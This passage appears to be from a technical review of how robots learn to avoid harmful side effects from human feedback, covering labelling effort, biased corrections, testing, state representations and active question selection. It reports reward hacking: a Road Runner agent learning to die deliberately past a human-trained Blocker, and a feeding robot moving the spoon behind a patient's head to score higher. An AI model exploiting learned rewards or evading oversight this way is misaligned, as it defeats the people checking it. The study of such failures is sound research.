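The work also takes some skill. According to Luo and colleagues, the robot improves faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. An operator who keeps guiding the arm all the way to success, as a beginner trying to help might, can make training unstable because the robot comes to overestimate how well it is doing. Some tasks are also too fast for anyone to correct, so they used 30 recorded demonstrations instead to teach an arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower.

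These hours teach the robot to do its task, but not necessarily to avoid side effects, because the reward depends almost entirely on whether the robot completes the task. An operator who also wanted the arm not to damage the table would have to watch for scratches too, which would probably take longer.

More recent systems still depend on a person in much the same way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests its method on five tasks with a real robot arm, each of which begins with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL and several of its successors for having to learn an entire task by trial and error instead of dividing it into stages. *UniIntervene++* (2026) says that the operator in current systems must monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the right correction. Its own system uses a learned program for these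 jobs and keeps the person as a backup.

#### Demonstrating without supervising

Another way to save the operator's time is to ask for help only after a failure. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm connected to a digital twin, a simulated copy of its workspace that a camera keeps up to date. If someone puts a larger obstacle on the table and the arm's policy fails in the simulation, an operator uses virtual reality to demonstrate a way around the obstacle. The robot then retrains in the simulation with nobody watching.

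The demonstrations were still hard work. One operator, who had occasionally used virtual reality, needed 230 attempts to record ten successful demonstrations, each of which had to reach the goal within five seconds without touching anything. This took 35 minutes, or three and a half minutes for every four or five seconds of usable movement. The operator rated the effort at 90 out of 100 on a standard workload questionnaire. Ten partial demonstrations, which got past the obstacle but stopped short of the goal, took 77 attempts and ten minutes.

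The benefit of the 35 minutes is less clear. Robots trained with the complete demonstrations and the researchers' own method succeeded in every final test, but so did robots trained without any demonstrations. The demonstrations made learning somewhat quicker. They also reduced the number of practice runs in which the gripper touched something from 422 to about 130 out of 3,000, but those contacts were simulated and did no damage.

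Demonstrations were more useful when Sun and colleagues put a pillar in the way. In the final tests, the best method with demonstrations succeeded 83% of the time, while robots without demonstrations never succeeded. However, a script produced those demonstrations, so they don't measure human effort. The effort figures come from one person in one session.

### When people give the wrong label

These estimates assume that every label is correct. People make mistakes, so the robot needs more labels to learn the same thing. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. If the owner's answers are half as efficient, the 500 labels become 1,000 and take 83 minutes, and the 7,000 become 14,000 and take more than 19 hours. This is only a rough guide, because those raters were comparing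 clips. Human answers can also work better than perfect ones, as they did for a simulated four-legged robot where the researchers had asked raters to prefer that it stood upright.

Checking labels can be worth the time. An early Blocker for Road Runner let through 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames, and the rate fell by a factor of 20.

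#### Corrections depend on how good the robot looks

Some errors in human feedback follow a pattern. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

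The researchers varied the robot's competence and how it moved. Left alone, the competent robot would have succeeded on 75% of attempts and the incompetent one on 25%. Its motion was legible (it exaggerated its direction so that people could quickly tell where it was going), predictable (it took the short, efficient path) or illegible (it started towards the wrong place). Ten people saw each of the six combinations.

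People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if competence had no effect. When the motion was legible or predictable, people were also more sensitive to flawed behaviour by the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes.

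One possible reason is fatigue, since the incompetent robot needed correcting on 48 of the 64 attempts and each correction meant moving the arm by hand. More precise corrections also tended to take more physical effort.

Whatever the reason, this is a problem for a robot that records a penalty of zero for every action the person doesn't penalize. People seem most likely to overlook mistakes at the start of training, when the robot makes the most of them. Later, as the robot improves, it may be penalized for actions that were fine. Wang and colleagues told their participants that they would earn extra money for successful attempts, so an unpaid owner might well be less careful.

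#### Praise for a friendly face

People also tend to praise more than they criticise. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an experiment in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. Eggers et al. suspected that a cute robot would make this worse, so they showed 14 people recordings of the same robot with two faces, one with large, low-set eyes like a baby's. Each person judged four recordings of each face, two of them failures, pressing one key for praise and another for criticism.

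The cute face got 2.65 times as much praise as criticism on average, and the plain one got 1.71 times as much. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance. It was tested only in the expected direction, and the p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The general preference for praise is better supported, because earlier studies also found it.

Eggers and colleagues tried to compensate for users who seemed too generous by randomly turning some of their praise into criticism. Their program identifies these users by comparing their praise with the true reward for the action, but a robot learning about a side effect has no true reward to use for this comparison.

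Having several people judge each action can also reduce errors, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. A majority vote among three people lowers the error rate to 2.8%, but triples the work. If the robot's face biases all three in the same way, they will make the same mistake, and the vote won't correct it.

#### How much is known about people's feedback?

Few studies of robots that work alongside people check whether the feedback people give is correct. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and found 20 studies that involved real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. It lists ten of these as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Eight of the 20 counted how much feedback people gave, but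 only two measured whether it was correct and one looked at its timing.

The review includes a virtual reality experiment on the timing of feedback. Some participants gave feedback on a robot's movements around them when prompted, and others gave it whenever they chose. The volunteered feedback was a better measure of how safe people felt, but it also takes more effort to give, because people have to stay attentive to notice when something feels wrong.

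### Testing the robot again

After the robot has learned from its labels, someone has to check whether it is safer. It will take routes that nobody has tested, even if its original task reward is unchanged.

When harm is rare, testing the robot takes a lot of human time, for the same reason that watching it does. To be 95% confident that the robot does harm on fewer than one run in 100, the owner needs 299 runs in a row without harm, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At a minute per run, that takes about five hours. For one run in 1,000, the owner needs 2,995 runs, which take about 50 hours. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the robot stays the same throughout. Another round of labels changes the robot, so the owner has to start the test again.

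A short test can make a robot look more reliable than it is. After training, Luo and colleagues' robot arm assembled the whole shelf in ten out of ten attempts, but a robot that fails one time in four would still get that result about 6% of the time.

Even a long test may be too short if the robot is still learning. The early Road Runner Blocker seemed to work until the system had played 16 million frames. The system then learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it, a death that the Blocker apparently did not recognise. Dying at the right moment let the system replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get. Deaths rose almost to the level of a system with no oversight.

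A simulator can do some of the testing. Sun and colleagues use a digital twin to simulate each job one episode ahead of the real arm. This takes a second or two, and the arm moves only if the simulated run reaches the goal without a collision. The method saves a tester many hours, but like exploration in a simulator, it covers only what somebody has put into the simulation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may not adapt to changes that its observations don't include.

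## Why does the rate of learning depend on the robot's state representation?

The amount of feedback a robot needs also depends on which features it uses to tell situations apart. In the experiments where 500 labels greatly reduced harm, the robot's state representation already included the floor type. Without that feature, the same 500 labels might teach the robot almost nothing, even if the owner chose them carefully.

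### One rug and three robots

With a flag for pushing the box, the earlier 15 × 15 room has 450 states. Each state allows four moves, which gives 1,800 state-action pairs. A 3 × 3 rug covers nine cells, and every push on the rug carries a penalty of 10, so 36 of the pairs (2%) are harmful. The straight route to the goal takes ten moves, three of them on the rug, and the route with no penalty takes twelve.

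Suppose three robots learn the penalty from different features. With as many labels as they could want, and ignoring the discount, they would end up with these estimates:

| Features used | Cases to learn | Penalty, straight route | Penalty, clean route | If the owner moves the rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and pushing | 1,800 | 30 | 0 | Has to start again |
| Floor type and pushing | 6 | 30 | 0 | Still correct |
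| Pushing only | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | Still wrong |

The robot that learns by location treats every cell as a separate case. After 500 random labels, it has received labels for about ten of the 36 harmful pairs and has no reason to avoid the other 26. It would need fewer labels if it generalised from neighbouring cells. But once the owner moves the rug, the robot will take detours around the bare floor where it used to be and drag the box over the rug in its new place.

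The second robot has the same six combinations to learn as in the earlier box-pushing experiments, so one label from the rug protects all nine cells. The robot still has to get that label, though. If it asks random questions without repeating any, the average number it needs to reach the first of K harmful pairs among N is

(N + 1) / (K + 1) = 1,801 / 37 ≈ 49.

If one answer covers all four moves from a cell, the figure is about 45. The robot also has a 13% chance of asking 100 questions about single moves without reaching the rug. With one well-chosen question per combination, it would need only six questions.

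The robot that observes only the pushing flag learns the average penalty per push. It can push the box in 225 cells, and nine of these are rug cells with a penalty of 10, so the average is 9 × 10 / 225 = 0.4. The route that avoids the rug involves more pushing, so the robot estimates a higher total penalty for it. Extra slack does not help because the robot still has no reason to choose that route, and extra labels only bring its estimate closer to 0.4 per push.

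### Slow learning and a floor under the error

Two different problems are at work here, and a standard formula separates them. Let R be the true penalty, φ the features the robot uses and R̂ the penalty it has learned. The expected squared error is

E[(R − R̂)²] = E[Var(R | φ)] + E[(E[R | φ] − R̂)²].

The term E[Var(R | φ)] measures how much the true penalty varies among cases that look identical to the robot, and labels do not affect it. The other term measures how far the robot's estimate is from the best one its features allow, and it shrinks as the robot receives more labels.

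For the pushing-only robot, 4% of pushes carry a penalty of 10 and the rest carry none, so the variance of the penalty is 0.04 × 0.96 × 100 = 3.84. If the robot averages n independent random labels about pushing, its expected squared error is 3.84 + 3.84/n. The error is 4.22 after ten labels and 3.88 after 100, and it never falls below 3.84. For the other two robots this variance is zero, because the pushing flag and either location or floor type together determine the penalty. The robot that learns by location learns slowly, but with enough feedback it will learn the correct penalties as long as nothing moves.

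The owner of the pushing-only robot appears to contradict themselves by approving of pushing in one place and penalising it in another. In principle, conflicting labels could alert the robot to a missing feature. But people also make mistakes, and a robot that assumed, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10% of answers are random could easily dismiss the 4% of labels that concern the rug as mistakes.

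The average also depends on which moves the owner labels. If the owner labels only the ten moves of the straight route, three of those moves are on the rug and the average rises to 3 per push. The robot then predicts a penalty of 30 for the straight route, which happens to be right, and 36 for the clean one.

### What happened when researchers removed the features

Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their feedback experiments with poorer state representations. They removed the surface type from box-pushing, leaving only the pushing flag, and removed puddles and pedestrians from driving, leaving only the car's speed. In both worlds, the missing features impaired the robots' learning and their ability to avoid harm. They add that labels for the same state and action may conflict, because the harm may also depend on features the robot can't represent.

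The driving case differs slightly from the rug case. Every label for slow driving is zero, so a car that represents only its speed can learn that slowing down is safe. Driving slowly everywhere would avoid all splashing but double the cost of the trip, and the slack in these problems was typically within 15% of the task's cost. On a route of 20 fast moves, a 15% slack allows three slow ones. If the route has three puddles that the car cannot distinguish from dry road, three slow moves chosen at random will cover 0.45 puddles on average.

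### When the missing feature is the past

For harm that depends on the whole trajectory, the missing feature is a memory of what the robot has already done. Srivastava and colleagues supply one with a finite-state controller, a small set of nodes with rules for moving from one to another. It works in three steps:

1. A labelling function turns each move into a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car is going fast and whether it is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby.
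2. Those facts determine the probability of moving to each of the controller's nodes.
3. At the end of the trajectory, the controller gives the category of side effect: none, mild or severe.

In the box-pushing test, the side effect is mild if the robot dirties up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirties more. On a nine-cell rug, it becomes severe at the third dirty cell. A controller could track this with five nodes, one each for zero, one, two, and three or more dirty cells and one final node, provided the robot never crosses the same cell twice.

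The robot learns the rules from complete trajectories, each with a single label for its category, so nobody has to design those nodes. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which node the controller was probably in at each step and adjusting the rules to fit the labels better.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the controllers on 75 trajectories for box-pushing and 300 for driving. The box-pushing controller classified only 67% to 69% of new trajectories correctly with four to six nodes, but 86% with seven and 91% with eight. In driving, accuracy rose from 74% with six nodes to 89% with seven. Too little memory seems to limit the robot much as a missing floor type does.

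#### Planning with a memory

The robot then plans over pairs of ordinary states and controller nodes. It does its task as well as it can within one limit on the total slack and another on how often each category of side effect may occur. An eight-node controller multiplies the number of states by eight, so the method still has the growth in computation that Srivastava and colleagues warn about. But the original model is unchanged, and nobody has to guess in advance what the robot should count.

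In box-pushing, a robot that had learned nothing about side effects caused severe harm in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. With the controller and a slack of 20%, it caused no harm. With a slack of 15%, the planner found no solution. In driving, severe harm fell from every run to none with a slack of 15%. These results are better than one might expect from controllers that misclassify about one trajectory in ten, perhaps because the robot can choose routes that are clearly harmless.

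The study also compares this method with the earlier lexicographic planner, which still caused severe harm in about 95% of runs or more in most of the tests. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of memory, because the lexicographic planner has the same per-choice limit that ruled out the detour round the rug. In one room where memory was irrelevant, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box at a cost of 5, which exactly equalled its slack. The planner ruled that out too, even with a perfect model of the harm. A fairer test would give both planners a limit on the total rather than on each choice.

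A person also has to write the labelling function. The controller can remember puddles only because somebody included them among the facts it receives. The same kind of memory would let the pushing-only robot count its pushes, but that would not help it protect the rug. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet tested the method with wrong labels, which they leave to future work.

### Why not give the robot every feature?

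To avoid the damage from missing features, a designer might give the robot every measurement its sensors can make and use the labels to learn which ones matter. One drawback is that the robot then needs more labels.

A standard argument from learning theory shows how the number grows when people compare pairs of trajectories. It makes several assumptions:

- The total penalty is a weighted sum of d features, such as the number of pushes on each type of floor.
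- Each weight has one of m possible values.
- The person always picks the less harmful trajectory, and there are no ties.
- The pairs are independent and come from the same source as the pairs used to test the robot.

The robot keeps any set of weights that agrees with all the answers so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, those weights will get at most a fraction ε of new comparisons wrong if the number of answers, n, satisfies

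n ≥ (d ln m + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If a set of weights has an error rate above ε, the probability that it agrees with all n answers is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are mᵈ possible sets, so the probability that any set with an error rate above ε agrees with all n answers is at most mᵈe^(−εn). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

Suppose penalties run from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, and ε and δ are both 5%. Then 348 comparisons are enough for six features, 1,355 for 27 and about 86,400 for 1,800. A robot may need fewer, so these figures are better for showing how the number of comparisons grows than for planning labelling time. The number of features can itself grow quickly. If harm depends on arbitrary combinations of ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 combinations to learn.

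The guarantee assumes that some set of weights fits the truth, which is false if an essential feature is missing. It also covers only comparisons like those the person has already made, but a robot that plans with its new penalties may start doing things that nobody has compared.

#### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly this can go. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true reward produced 52,326 comparisons for each task, and the robot had all the features it needed. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but they produced poor behaviour:

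| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the example trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. In those trajectories, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicts success about as well as the distance between them. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so the robot could increase its reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This robot scored 277 under the learned reward, higher than the successful robot's 124, so more practice with the same reward would not have helped.

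Researchers call it causal confusion when a robot bases its reward on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the examples. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and systems could learn to run right instead of collecting it.

Irrelevant features give a robot more ways to make this mistake. In the reaching task, the speed of the arm's joints correlated slightly with reward in the examples, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The more such features Tien and colleagues left in, the worse it performed. Similarly, if the sun falls only on the rug while the owner is giving labels, a robot with a light sensor could fit every label by avoiding bright floor, then drag the box over the rug after sunset.

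Leaving out a relevant feature was no better. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing that information. So the robot could feed the patient without the information, but needed it to learn from comparisons why some attempts were better than others. Similarly, a robot that can't sense the floor can still follow a clean route, but it may not be able to learn from its owner's labels why that route is better.

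A state representation may be insufficient even if it includes all the relevant measurements. The scratching robot had these measurements and still failed, even with more data and a larger model. Its performance improved greatly once the researchers added a single feature recording whether it had scratched successfully.

A program generated these comparisons, and a robot that keeps asking for labels as it learns may correct some of the errors. But the results suggest that prediction accuracy is a poor safety check and that an owner would have to test the robot's behaviour. In the experiments with noisy answers, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

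### Teaching a missing feature

People usually know which aspect of the robot's behaviour they dislike, even if the robot has no feature for it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that robotics researchers should explicitly try to match the robot's representation to the person's, as well as teaching the robot the task. One way to do this is to let the person teach the robot the missing feature directly.

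Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, give the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The owner pushes the arm away, but the robot has no feature for its distance from the laptop, so the push makes no sense to it. To detect this, the robot treats a person's correction τ as a choice with probability proportional to

e^(βR(τ)),

where R is the reward under the robot's current features. A high β means that the correction is close to the best one by those features, and a β near zero means that it looks random. If the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. A careless push could presumably set off the same request.

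The person teaches the feature with movements that Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. The person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and leads it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights. The robot assumes that the feature weakens along each trace, so every pair of positions on a trace gives it a comparison. The traces had 39 positions on average, and one of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. Ten give 7,410, plus another 90 because the robot treats all the starting points as equally strong and all the end points as equally weak. These comparisons are far from independent, but making ten arm movements is much less work than answering 7,500 questions. The robot then uses the original push to decide how much weight to give the new feature.

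Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real arm with seven joints, using up to 20 traces per feature, or 40 for the two hardest. The learned features generally became more accurate with more traces, even in positions far from any trace. They also compared the method with one that learns a reward from full demonstrations. Traces gave more accurate rewards than the same number of demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data points. With ten of each, traces also led to better movements.

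#### Could the owner of a rug do this?

Twelve people who were new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much better than an untrained network and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. All 12 had technical backgrounds and 11 were men. The researchers also told them which features to teach, whereas an owner would have to work out which features the robot lacked.

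The method also suits some features better than others. Distance from a laptop changes gradually, but a feature based on a rug changes suddenly at the rug's edge, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such features cumbersome to teach. A feature like comfort may be too abstract to teach at all.

A trace creates a new feature from measurements the robot already has. The arm could learn about the laptop because its 27 raw measurements included the laptop's position. If none of a robot's sensors can distinguish a rug from bare floor, traces will not help. More measurements also brought back misleading correlations. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they gave the robot only the type of measurement that suited each feature. This required someone to know roughly which measurements were relevant.

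*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them. A rug, a laptop and a sleeping cat would each need their own set of traces, so the teaching time grows with the number of things the person cares about.

### Learning what to look for in an image

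A camera would probably pick up the difference between a rug and bare floor, but it also picks up everything else in view. Even a small colour image of 100 × 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. Robots usually pass images through a vision encoder, a neural network that condenses each image into a much shorter list of features, but the encoder may discard features the robot needs, such as those that distinguish the rug from the floor.

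Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, use human feedback to adjust the encoder before the robot learns a reward. Their method is called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, or RAPL. A person ranks three videos of a robot at work, and the encoder learns to place the best video closer to the second than to the third. If d₁₂ and d₁₃ are those two distances, the model's probability of this order is

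P = e^(−d₁₂) / (e^(−d₁₂) + e^(−d₁₃)).

RAPL measures the distance between two videos using optimal transport, which matches their frames so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. Once the encoder is trained, the robot receives more reward the more closely its frames match those of a good demonstration. RAPL therefore uses all the rankings to train the encoder and needs no separate reward model. The simulated robots also needed ten expert demonstrations, which are not included in the count of rankings.

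The 2023 tests used a simulated person and 150 rankings. In the test most like the rug example, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. It succeeded about 80% of the time with RAPL, about the same as with the true reward. A reward that measured only visual progress towards the goal was high even when the robot went straight through the zone. But a reward model trained directly on the same rankings was also competitive in this simple environment, so the test is weak evidence for RAPL in particular.

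The difference was much larger with a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects together. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time and the direct reward model no more than about 10%. The direct model improved with 300 rankings but still succeeded much less often than RAPL. Tian and colleagues found that the direct model's encoder responded to the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's responded mainly to the objects and the goal. RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

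In all these simulations, the robot's policy received exact measurements of the scene, and only the reward used images. This setup is easier than one where the policy must also find the objects in an image.

#### Twenty rankings from a real person

A follow-up, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used RAPL on a real robot arm. The robot could already do three tasks, but it often did them in ways a person would object to. It touched the inside of a cup of water, grabbed a fork by the tines or crushed a bag of chips. The researchers collected 20 human rankings per task and trained RAPL on them. They then used the resulting reward to produce 200 artificial rankings and retrained the robot on those. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the person wanted:

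| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward model, 20 | Direct reward model, 60 | 100 human rankings, no reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each figure comes from only 15 arrangements of the objects, so a difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two attempts. The gains over the original robot are less likely to be due to chance. Even after this training, though, the robot mishandled the chips about three times in ten and the fork half the time.

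Real rankings also took much longer than the five seconds estimated earlier for a simple comparison. According to Tian and colleagues, collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. If a day means eight hours, each ranking takes 2.4 minutes and 20 take 48 minutes. An owner who needs only 20 rankings instead of 100 would then save more than three hours per task.

#### Features from pretrained models

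Instead of collecting human rankings, one could use an encoder already trained on a huge collection of images. In a simulated task of pushing objects together, Tian and colleagues measured how closely different rewards matched the true reward in ordering the moments of a video, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. RAPL scored 0.59 and the direct reward model scored 0.38. Three pretrained encoders, used without further training, scored between −0.10 and 0.03. One of them, R3M, had learned from videos paired with language, so some exposure to language was not enough to match the true reward's ordering.

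The three encoders date from 2022 or earlier, and larger models trained on images and text together may well recognise a rug more reliably. That would add the missing floor type to the robot's state representation without anyone teaching it. The owner would still need to tell the robot whether they mind dirt on the rug, but with so few cases to learn, a handful of well-chosen labels might be enough.

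## How can a robot learn more from each answer?

A robot with the right features can still waste its owner's time by asking the wrong questions. In the room with the nine-cell rug, a robot that asked at random needed about 49 questions to reach its first harmful push, although six well-chosen ones would have covered every combination of floor type and pushing. The robot does not know at the start which six to ask, but it can use the answers it already has to choose the next questions, an approach researchers call active learning.

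Anand and Saisubramanian developed a method of this kind, adaptive feedback selection, in which the robot chooses which situations to ask about and the format of each question. They presented it at a workshop in 2024. In February 2026, they and three co-authors published a fuller version, which includes a study with a real robot arm.

### One round of questions

One of their simulated robots crosses a city by the shortest route. Driving over grass is mild harm, and driving over grass with puddles is severe harm. The robot learns in rounds:

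1. It groups states with similar features into clusters. In the city, there are three: concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles.
2. It checks how wrong its predictions were in each cluster in the last round, and picks more states from the clusters where it did worst.
3. It picks a feedback format, taking into account how likely the person is to answer, how much effort an answer takes and how the robot did with that format before.
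4. It asks the person about the chosen states, retrains a random forest on the labels and starts again.

For step 2, the robot needs a number for how wrong it was. In each state, it compares two sets of shares. One, p̂, is the share of the state's actions that cause no harm, mild harm and severe harm according to the feedback. The other, q̂, holds the shares that the robot predicted before it received that feedback. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

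D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) · ln(p̂(l) / q̂(l)), summed over the three categories l.

The divergence is zero if the shares match and grows as they differ more. Its average over the states sampled from cluster k is the cluster's score, IG(k). The cluster's weight, W_k, is that score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the robot asks about N states per round, it takes W_k × N of them from cluster k, rounded down, but always at least one. It takes any remaining states from the cluster with the highest weight.

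Suppose the scores are 0.6 for grass with puddles, 0.2 for dry grass and 0 for concrete, and the robot asks about ten states. The weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so it picks seven states with puddles, two with dry grass and one with concrete. Without the question about concrete, the robot could never find out if it was wrong about concrete.

A wrong answer from the owner also widens the gap, so the robot asks more about that kind of state. The extra questions are more work for the owner, but they give the owner a chance to correct the mistake. However, the method assumes that any answer the owner gives is accurate and immediate.

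#### Two problems with the measure

Anand and Saisubramanian illustrate the measure with a state that has four actions. The robot predicted that all four were safe, so its predicted shares were (1, 0, 0). The person then disapproved of one. Plain approval cannot indicate severity, so the robot recorded the action as severely harmful, which made the shares (0.75, 0, 0.25). The formula divides by the robot's predicted share of severe harm, which is zero, so the divergence is infinite. A working program has to replace each zero with a small number, and the divergence depends on that number. It is 0.60 with 0.01 and 1.17 with 0.001.

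The other problem is harder to fix, because the shares do not record which action is harmful. Suppose moving left would break a vase, but the robot predicts that moving right would. One action in four is severe in both cases, so the divergence is zero. The robot will ask less about such states, and it may well move left. The formula in the December 2024 version avoided this problem by comparing the labels action by action, but it treated the categories as probabilities.

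The robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking. In the simulations, robots that stopped once the divergence fell below a set threshold caused about as little harm as those that used a whole budget of 400. (The published pseudocode reverses this condition, so the paper's text is the better guide.) But falling below the threshold only shows that the model agrees with the labels collected so far. The robot can stop too early if those labels are wrong, or if the model gets the share of each label right but assigns the labels to the wrong actions.

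### Choosing the format

The robot scores each format f and asks for the one with the highest score:

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(ln t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers in that format, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the round number and n_f is how many times the person has answered in that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. V_f is the average divergence between the labels and the robot's predictions after the robot has retrained on those labels.

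The square root encourages the robot to try formats it has rarely used. The algorithm deducts C(f) from the budget for every request, even if the person ignores it.

The workshop paper *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects in Autonomous Agents* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the values used for two simulated tasks. In the annotated formats, the person also says whether the harm is mild or severe.

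| Format | Chance of an answer, ψ | Cost, C | ψ / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.60 | 5 | 0.120 |
| Annotated correction | 0.65 | 6 | 0.108 |
| Correction | 0.70 | 8 | 0.088 |
| Annotated approval | 0.60 | 7 | 0.086 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |

For example, if V_f is 0.5 for every format and the robot has received three demonstrations and two approvals at round 10, demonstrations score 0.24 + 0.88 = 1.12 and approvals score 0.11 + 1.07 = 1.18. The robot asks for approval, mainly because it has done so less often. By round 100, with 30 demonstrations and 20 approvals, the scores are 0.63 and 0.59, so the robot asks for a demonstration. The robot mostly rotates through the formats early on, and cost and probability matter more later.

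These effort figures are questionable. An annotated correction is listed as taking less effort than a plain one, which is odd because the person has to say more. In the later study with the robot arm, people rated approval as the least work and demonstrations as the most, which is the reverse of the table.

#### Why divide by the information gain?

The February 2026 article calls V_f the "information gain" of a format. This makes the rule look backwards, because dividing by information gain would lead the robot to choose the formats that teach it least.

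The workshop paper clears up most of the confusion. It calls V_f "information divergence", defines information gain as its inverse and explains that a lower V_f is better. V_f measures what the robot still gets wrong after training, so dividing by it is deliberate and the newer name is misleading.

The rule still has a weakness, because a small remaining error can mean either that the robot learned a lot or that it had nothing to learn. Suppose a correction reduces the divergence from 0.60 to 0.10, while an approval confirms the robot's prediction and leaves the divergence at 0.05. If the two formats have the same cost and chance of an answer, the approval gets twice the score for its information, although it taught the robot nothing. Using the drop in divergence would avoid this, since the drop is 0.50 for the correction and zero for the approval. The robot already calculates the earlier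 divergence when it weights its clusters.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Asking mainly about states where the robot was wrong makes empty confirmations less common. But in the workshop experiments with equal costs and probabilities, the robot mostly chose approval or annotated approval in later rounds. Anand and Saisubramanian say this is because approval can cover any action, whereas a correction concerns only what the robot was about to do. A preference for easily predicted answers could have produced the same pattern.

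#### Questions that people can answer

One can also estimate what an answer is worth before asking for it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a robot that simply asks where it is most uncertain about the person's answer may ask questions that the person cannot answer either. They choose questions by information gain instead, which in its standard form is

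gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | preferences).

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's preferences exactly.

If the robot shows two nearly identical deliveries, the person is equally likely to pick either. Both terms are 1 bit, so the robot gains no information. Now suppose one delivery crosses the rug and the other takes longer, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner cares more about the rug or about time. If either kind of owner would pick the matching delivery 95% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The gain is also zero when the robot can already predict the answer with certainty, a case that V_f handles badly. Bıyık and colleagues also use the trade-off to decide when further questions have become redundant or too burdensome.

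### Results in simulation

In December 2024, Anand and Saisubramanian tested adaptive feedback selection in four simulated worlds: the city, a room with vases, a box-pushing task and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The feedback came from a program in the first three and from recordings of people playing in Freeway.

They compared the adaptive method with a robot that had no feedback and one that knew every penalty. Other alternatives always chose the least demanding format, always chose the one most likely to get an answer, or used the full method but asked about random states. The last alternative was reward inference, an earlier method that picks a format by estimating how rationally the person answers in it. The adaptive method caused as little harm as these alternatives or less.

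It was slower, however. The table shows the average cost of finishing the task, with most actions costing 1, in the three worlds that appear in both versions of the study:

| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
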